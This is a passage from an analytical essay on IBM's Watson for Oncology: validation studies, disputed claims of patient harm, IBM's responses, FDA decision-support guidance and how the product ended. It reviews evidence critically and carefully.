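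"Seriously flawed" probably meant something milder than Norden's "unsafe". In another description of the same results, the options in the worst third were completely different from those the Danish oncologists would have used, with no mention of danger. The doctor said this was because the Americans who trained the program relied on studies that European doctors would discard. The Danes may well have been right, but a disagreement about evidence, even a serious one, does not establish that a third of the options would have hurt anyone.

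The Bangkok study by Suwanvecho and colleagues was more careful, although IBM paid for it. Doctors at Bumrungrad hospital had treated the patients in 2017 and 2018 without seeing Watson's options. Researchers then formed 313 pairs by matching each treatment with one of Watson's green options that was available in Thailand. They did not further examine the 166 pairs in which the two treatments were the same. For the other 147, staff hid which treatment was Watson's, shuffled the pairs and gave them to a panel of experienced oncologists from the hospital.

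The researchers reported separately how often the panel found only Watson's option unacceptable, only the clinicians' treatment unacceptable, or both. Adding the "both" column to each of the others gives the totals for Watson and for the clinicians.

| Cancer | Pairs | Only Watson's unacceptable | Only clinicians' unacceptable | Both unacceptable | Watson's total | Clinicians' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
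| Breast | 126 | 18 | 15 | 18 | 36 (29%) | 33 (26%) |
| Lung | 88 | 19 | 4 | 5 | 24 (27%) | 9 (10%) |
| Colon | 70 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 11 (16%) | 3 (4%) |
| Rectal | 29 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 (14%) | 2 (7%) |
| All | 313 | 47 | 19 | 28 | 75 (24%) | 47 (15%) |

Watson did worse than the clinicians overall and much worse for lung cancer, but about the same for breast cancer. The paper's headline figure, that 70 percent of Watson's options were acceptable, is too low because it omits the 19 pairs in which the panel rejected only the clinicians' treatment. With those pairs included, the panel accepted 76 percent of Watson's options.

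The panel called a treatment "unacceptable" if it went against Bumrungrad's own practice. This gave the clinicians an advantage, since they worked at the same hospital as the panel. The panel met in 2019, after practice had changed, and rejected both treatments for one rectal cancer patient as outdated. In other cases it objected that chemotherapy was too toxic for a 75-year-old, or that a patient was too frail for it. The researchers did not collect reasons systematically, so nobody can sort the 75 rejected options into dangerous, outdated and merely unfamiliar.

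For one patient with stage IV lung cancer, the panel rejected Watson's suggestion of two chemotherapy drugs plus bevacizumab because of the bleeding risk and because the clinicians' choice was cheaper. For a 70-year-old with the same stage of disease, the panel accepted the same combination and rejected the clinicians' plan to give only palliative radiation. The rejection of bevacizumab does not confirm the example in Norden's slides, because the paper does not describe the patient as bleeding and cost was part of the objection. The two decisions show how much the drug's safety depends on the patient.

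The most favourable result came from a second study of the 1,977 Chinese breast cancer cases, published in 2020, in which the ten oncologists could change their decisions after seeing Watson's options. They changed 105 decisions, or 5 percent, and their adherence to the NCCN guidelines rose by 0.5 percent, a small but statistically significant improvement. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite the same research for a much bigger increase, from 89 to 97 percent. The two figures are roughly compatible if the bigger one covers only the 105 changed decisions, because eight percent of 105 is about eight patients, or 0.4 percent of the whole group.

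The program followed the guidelines less often than the doctors did, yet it brought them slightly closer to the guidelines, most likely because they adopted its good suggestions and ignored the others. IBM said people should use the product this way, and it helped a little here, where the users were trained oncologists who had already made up their own minds.

A net change of half a percent can also hide decisions that got worse. The 2025 review *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* describes a test that counted improvements separately, though for a different system, which was built directly on written guidelines. When tumor boards changed a decision after using that system, the new decision was better in 75 percent of cases.

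## Whether patients were harmed, and how IBM and others responded

Nobody seems to have publicly identified a patient harmed by Watson for Oncology's advice. This doesn't show that no patients were harmed, but within two days of STAT's story the press had begun to treat it as if it did.

On 25 July 2018, STAT and MSK both commented on whether patients had been harmed. Fortune, Advisory Board and the trade site Healthcare Dive then summarised the story. IBM's Deborah DiSanzo responded to it in a blog post on 6 August. Becker's Hospital Review quotes her post in *IBM Watson Health refutes media reports that its product is failing*.

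| Date (2018) | Speaker | Statement about harm |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | STAT | The documents made no mention of actual harm to patients |
| 25 July | MSK, to STAT | MSK believed the lung cancer recommendation came from IBM's system testing and did not go to a real patient |
| 27 July | Morris, in Fortune | "no patients were harmed" |
| 27 July | Advisory Board | MSK believed that all the bad recommendations in the documents came from system testing |
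| After 25 July | Healthcare Dive | No patients died, "according to STAT" |
| 6 August | DiSanzo, for IBM | The option STAT cited came from internal testing, "not a real patient" |

STAT's sentence was about the documents. Its reporters had seen only portions of the slides, and Norden had written them to criticise the product's training and evidence, so he could easily have left out what happened to patients. Morris omitted the reference to the documents and presented the claim as a fact about patients. He also dated the allegations to "two years ago", although the second presentation was exactly one year old. Healthcare Dive changed "harmed" to "died" and attributed the claim to STAT, which had written nothing about deaths.

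Advisory Board applied MSK's remark about one lung cancer patient to every bad recommendation in the slides. That is probably wrong if Norden's account is correct, because he reported that customers had found some of the recommendations, and those are unlikely to have come from IBM's internal testing. Customers may still have found them using invented patients, as the Copenhagen oncologists apparently did.

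IBM does not seem to have claimed that no patient was ever harmed. DiSanzo wrote that the company was "100 percent focused on patient safety" and that treatment decisions were always up to the doctor and patient, but her factual claim covered only one recommendation. MSK's spokeswoman, Caitlin Hool, went further in one respect, telling STAT that the program "provides safe treatment options". That is hard to reconcile with Norden's slides unless IBM had fixed the faults by then.

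### How far the reassurances go

The bleeding man was probably a test case. DiSanzo of IBM, which ran the tests, said so outright, and MSK said it "believes" he was. Nobody has contradicted them, and a tester might well invent such a patient to see whether the program took account of the bleeding.

Neither said which version of the program the testers used. If IBM fixed the fault before releasing that version, the testing worked as intended, as MSK suggested. If hospitals already had that version, a doctor who entered a similar patient's details could have received the same advice. By the time of Norden's presentations, hospitals in Asia had been using the program for about a year and a half.

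IBM's other reassurance was that a doctor always decides. On IBM's blog, the deputy chief health officer of Watson Health had called the program "a complement to an oncologist, not a replacement". Michael Hogarth, a professor of biomedical informatics in San Diego, thought the law also treated the decision as the doctor's. He told Medscape Medical News that the doctor is fully responsible, just like one who relies on a textbook with a misprint (Nelson, 2018, *IBM Watson Oncology*). But in Hogarth's comparison the patient still has a bad outcome. Legal responsibility determines who is to blame, but it doesn't protect the patient if the doctor misses the mistake.

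Whether a doctor would catch a bad recommendation depended on the mistake and on the doctor. Most oncologists would have refused to give bevacizumab to a man who was already bleeding heavily, because the drug's warning was prominent. An outdated or slightly inferior regimen is much easier to miss. Hogarth pointed out that decision support tends to help non-specialists most, because they have the most to learn from it. But non-specialists, such as those at the hospital in Ulaanbaatar, are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

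Watson for Oncology was useful only if it sometimes changed doctors' minds. In August 2018 IBM's John Kelly cited a statement from Manipal Hospitals that the program was changing recommendations by the hospitals' tumor board in 9 to 11 percent of cases. It could presumably change some decisions for the worse, so IBM couldn't treat the doctor's final say as a guarantee of safety. IBM could reasonably argue that the good changes outnumbered the bad ones, and the study of Chinese breast cancer patients lends this a little support.

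The absence of any reported harm is less reassuring because nobody had been looking for it. Cancer patients often get worse on the right treatment, and chemotherapy makes many of them ill, so a doctor who saw a bad outcome would have had little reason to suspect the software. To detect either harm or benefit, researchers would have had to compare patients whose doctors used Watson with similar patients whose doctors did not. In 2017, STAT had found no clinical trial of the product. A year later, The Wall Street Journal reported that no published research showed Watson improving patients' outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

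Rare harm would also have been spread across many hospitals. As an illustration, if bad advice had injured one in a thousand of the 84,000 patients IBM counted across its cancer products in 2018, that would be 84 people at 230 hospitals, or about one for every three hospitals. Most hospitals would have had no case, and hardly any would have had enough to notice a pattern.

In the United States, a company that sells a medical device must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it learns that the device may have caused a death or serious injury. IBM had this duty only if Watson for Oncology was legally a device.

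### The regulators' position

IBM had lobbied to keep Watson from being regulated as a medical device. According to Fierce Healthcare's summary of STAT's reporting, the company spent a total of $26.4 million on lobbying between 2013 and June 2017, though IBM said only a fraction of this concerned health software.

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, gave IBM part of what it wanted. It excluded some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a device, provided doctors can review the basis for the advice themselves. The law firm Haynes Boone's alert *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that makers of qualifying software do not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after sale. So if Watson for Oncology qualified, IBM had no duty under the device rules to report injuries. Most of the hospitals using it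 were outside the United States anyway.

It was unclear whether the program qualified, because its ranking was not based on the articles it displayed. The FDA does not seem to have ruled publicly on the question. The agency had planned to issue guidance in early 2018, but according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Long-Awaited Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022), the final version came out on 28 September 2022. IBM had withdrawn the product by then.

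The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Under the current text, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
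- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's details or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Watson for Oncology would probably have met the first three conditions, because staff typed in the patient's details and the FDA accepts ranked lists of treatments. The last condition would have been harder to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they arrived at the recommendations, which data they used and how the software performed in validation studies, so that doctors can judge whether the data represent their own patients. IBM would have had to tell hospitals that one or two doctors per cancer had chosen treatments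 for a few hundred invented patients. It might still have been able to keep the method, because the guidance mentions expert panels as one possible basis for recommendations.

Two of the FDA's examples resemble Watson. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs using the results of clinical studies. The FDA does not count it as a device, because the doctor can see the studies, the basis for the ranking, and the warnings and contraindications on the drugs' labels. The other ranks depression treatments in a similar way but doesn't provide the full studies or the warnings, and the FDA counts it as a device. A label warning next to the bevacizumab option would have given the bleeding man's doctor a good chance of catching the error, even if the ranking stayed wrong.

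The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the last condition in other ways, but the FDA clearly doesn't consider a doctor's final say enough. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or overlook something the software omitted. The health secretary can also bring exempt software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But the secretary would need evidence of the danger, and the device rules don't require makers of exempt software to collect it.

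### IBM's wider defence

IBM talked more about the product's progress than about safety. It told Morris that STAT's portrayal was "not an accurate or timely representation". IBM said Watson for Oncology now covered 13 cancers and had gone through 11 software releases in the past year, adding national guidelines for cancers "ranging from colon to liver cancer". It also said its oncology and genomics products were in use at 230 hospitals and had "supported care" for more than 84,000 patients, almost double the number at the end of 2017.

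The complaint about timeliness was fair, because the slides were a year old and the new guidelines at least nominally addressed one of Norden's criticisms. But the number of releases doesn't show which faults IBM had fixed. The statement did not mention the training cases or the bleeding patient, and IBM didn't specify what was inaccurate.

The figures for hospitals and patients also covered more than Watson for Oncology. Kelly wrote in August that IBM's three cancer tools together were in use at 230 hospitals and health organisations and had reached 84,000 patients, as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018). The other two tools were Watson for Clinical Trial Matching, which looks for trials a patient could join, and Watson for Genomics, which interprets the genetic sequence of a tumour.

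STAT had reported that 230 hospitals used Watson for Oncology, and Healthcare Dive attributed the 84,000 patients to that product alone. Watson for Oncology's real totals were probably lower, since nearly 3,000 veterans with advanced cancer had used a different product, Watson for Genomics, through the Department of Veterans Affairs alone. The apparent rise from about 50 hospitals in September 2017 to 230 in July 2018 may therefore be partly due to the inclusion of other Watson products in the later count.

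### The Wall Street Journal's report and Kelly's reply

On 11 August 2018 The Wall Street Journal published its own investigation, "IBM Has a Watson Dilemma", by Hernandez and Greenwald, based on documents and dozens of interviews with medical centres, companies and doctors. According to passages quoted by WRAL TechWire, a North Carolina business news site, the article reported that more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had halted or shrunk their Watson cancer projects, and that the tools had "limited impact on patients".

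Some of the findings supported Norden's slides. The Journal reported that the program sometimes lacked data on rare or recurring cancers, and that treatments were changing faster than its trainers could update it. Other complaints concerned Watson for Genomics. Lukas Wartman, a cancer doctor in St. Louis who had free access to Watson, told the newspaper he rarely used it because "you never know what you're really going to get".

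Kelly replied the same day with a post called "Setting the Record Straight". He accused the newspaper of distorting and ignoring facts, and wrote that suggesting patients had not benefited ignored what doctors around the world had told its reporters. He gave six examples, which Nelson lists. At the Mayo Clinic, enrolment in breast cancer trials had risen from 3.5 to 6.3 patients a month after the trial-matching tool was introduced, and an Arkansas practice had cut its matching time by 78 percent. Two others were about genomics.

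Only the remaining two concerned Watson for Oncology. One was that MSK's doctors had helped train it on 13 cancers, which does not show how it affected patients. The other was Manipal's 93 percent agreement rate and the hospital's statement about changed recommendations. The success of trial matching, which may well have been a good product, did not address doubts about the treatment advice.

Some observers thought the press had been too harsh. In *The Shaming of Watson*, Selanikio conceded that IBM had hyped the system relentlessly, but argued that most doctors who used it seemed to find it useful and that there was no evidence of widespread opposition among them. STAT's 2017 investigation had also found many satisfied users. But Norden had reported loud complaints from doctors, and a doctor can be happy with a program without knowing how often it gives bad advice.

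### Shah's silent test

Nigam Shah, the Stanford researcher who had criticised IBM's marketing, told Nelson that a hospital could test Watson by first running it in "silent mode". Staff would record its advice on every case without acting on it, and compare it with what the doctors did. If that showed the program was safe, the hospital could start showing doctors the advice, and then follow patients to see whether those with a Watson recommendation did better.

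The silent stage would have the same weakness as the agreement studies if the hospital only counted matches, so someone would have to judge the disagreements, as the Bangkok panel did. But it would expose no patient to bad advice, and it would measure the share of recommendations that were dangerous, a figure missing from STAT's story. A hospital that found no dangerous recommendations in 300 consecutive cases could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 cases without one, probably from several hospitals.

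The later stage would be slower and more expensive, because survival differences can take years to appear. Norden had warned his colleagues that this kind of rigorous study could embarrass IBM. Shah said that until someone had done this work, an oncologist should "ignore the noise and chatter and wait for more proof points".

### The end of the product and later accounts of it

IBM shelved Watson for Oncology and discontinued Watson for Genomics around the end of 2020, according to Lohr (2021) in the New York Times article *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* Lohr does not attribute the decision to unsafe advice. Current and former IBM managers and scientists told him that the company had taken on big, difficult projects too early. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had recommended starting with something narrower, such as predicting whether a patient would react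 badly to a particular drug, but he said he was told he didn't understand.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell healthcare data and analytics assets from Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The deal left out IBM's core Watson technology, according to *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022). Francisco Partners completed the purchase on 30 June, named the new company Merative and announced six product families, which did not include Watson for Oncology (Francisco Partners, 2022).

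Later accounts often confuse the product with other Watson projects. Dark Daily, a news site for medical laboratories, wrote that MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston ended its work with IBM in 2018, citing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The quotation comes from Norden's slides about the program MSK trained. MD Anderson's project was a separate tool, Oncology Expert Advisor, which the hospital abandoned before those slides existed. Lohr reports that it did so in 2016, after spending $62 million.

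Pharma Manufacturing's *IBM pulling the plug on Watson AI sales for drug discovery* (2019) linked the story to a research tool for developing new drugs instead of Watson for Oncology. It also confused two sets of invented patients when it attributed the bad advice to internal tests on "fake cancer patients". The synthetic cases Norden criticised were used for training, while IBM's remark about testing concerned the bleeding man.

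The story was still circulating in 2026, sometimes with an error about harm that was the opposite of Fortune's. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 225* lists cancer patients among those the system allegedly "harmed", although neither STAT nor the slides, as STAT reported them, identified any patient who was harmed. The entry may list them only because the database's standard form has a space for injured parties. It also describes MSK as a customer that criticised the product, when MSK had trained it and was publicly defending it.
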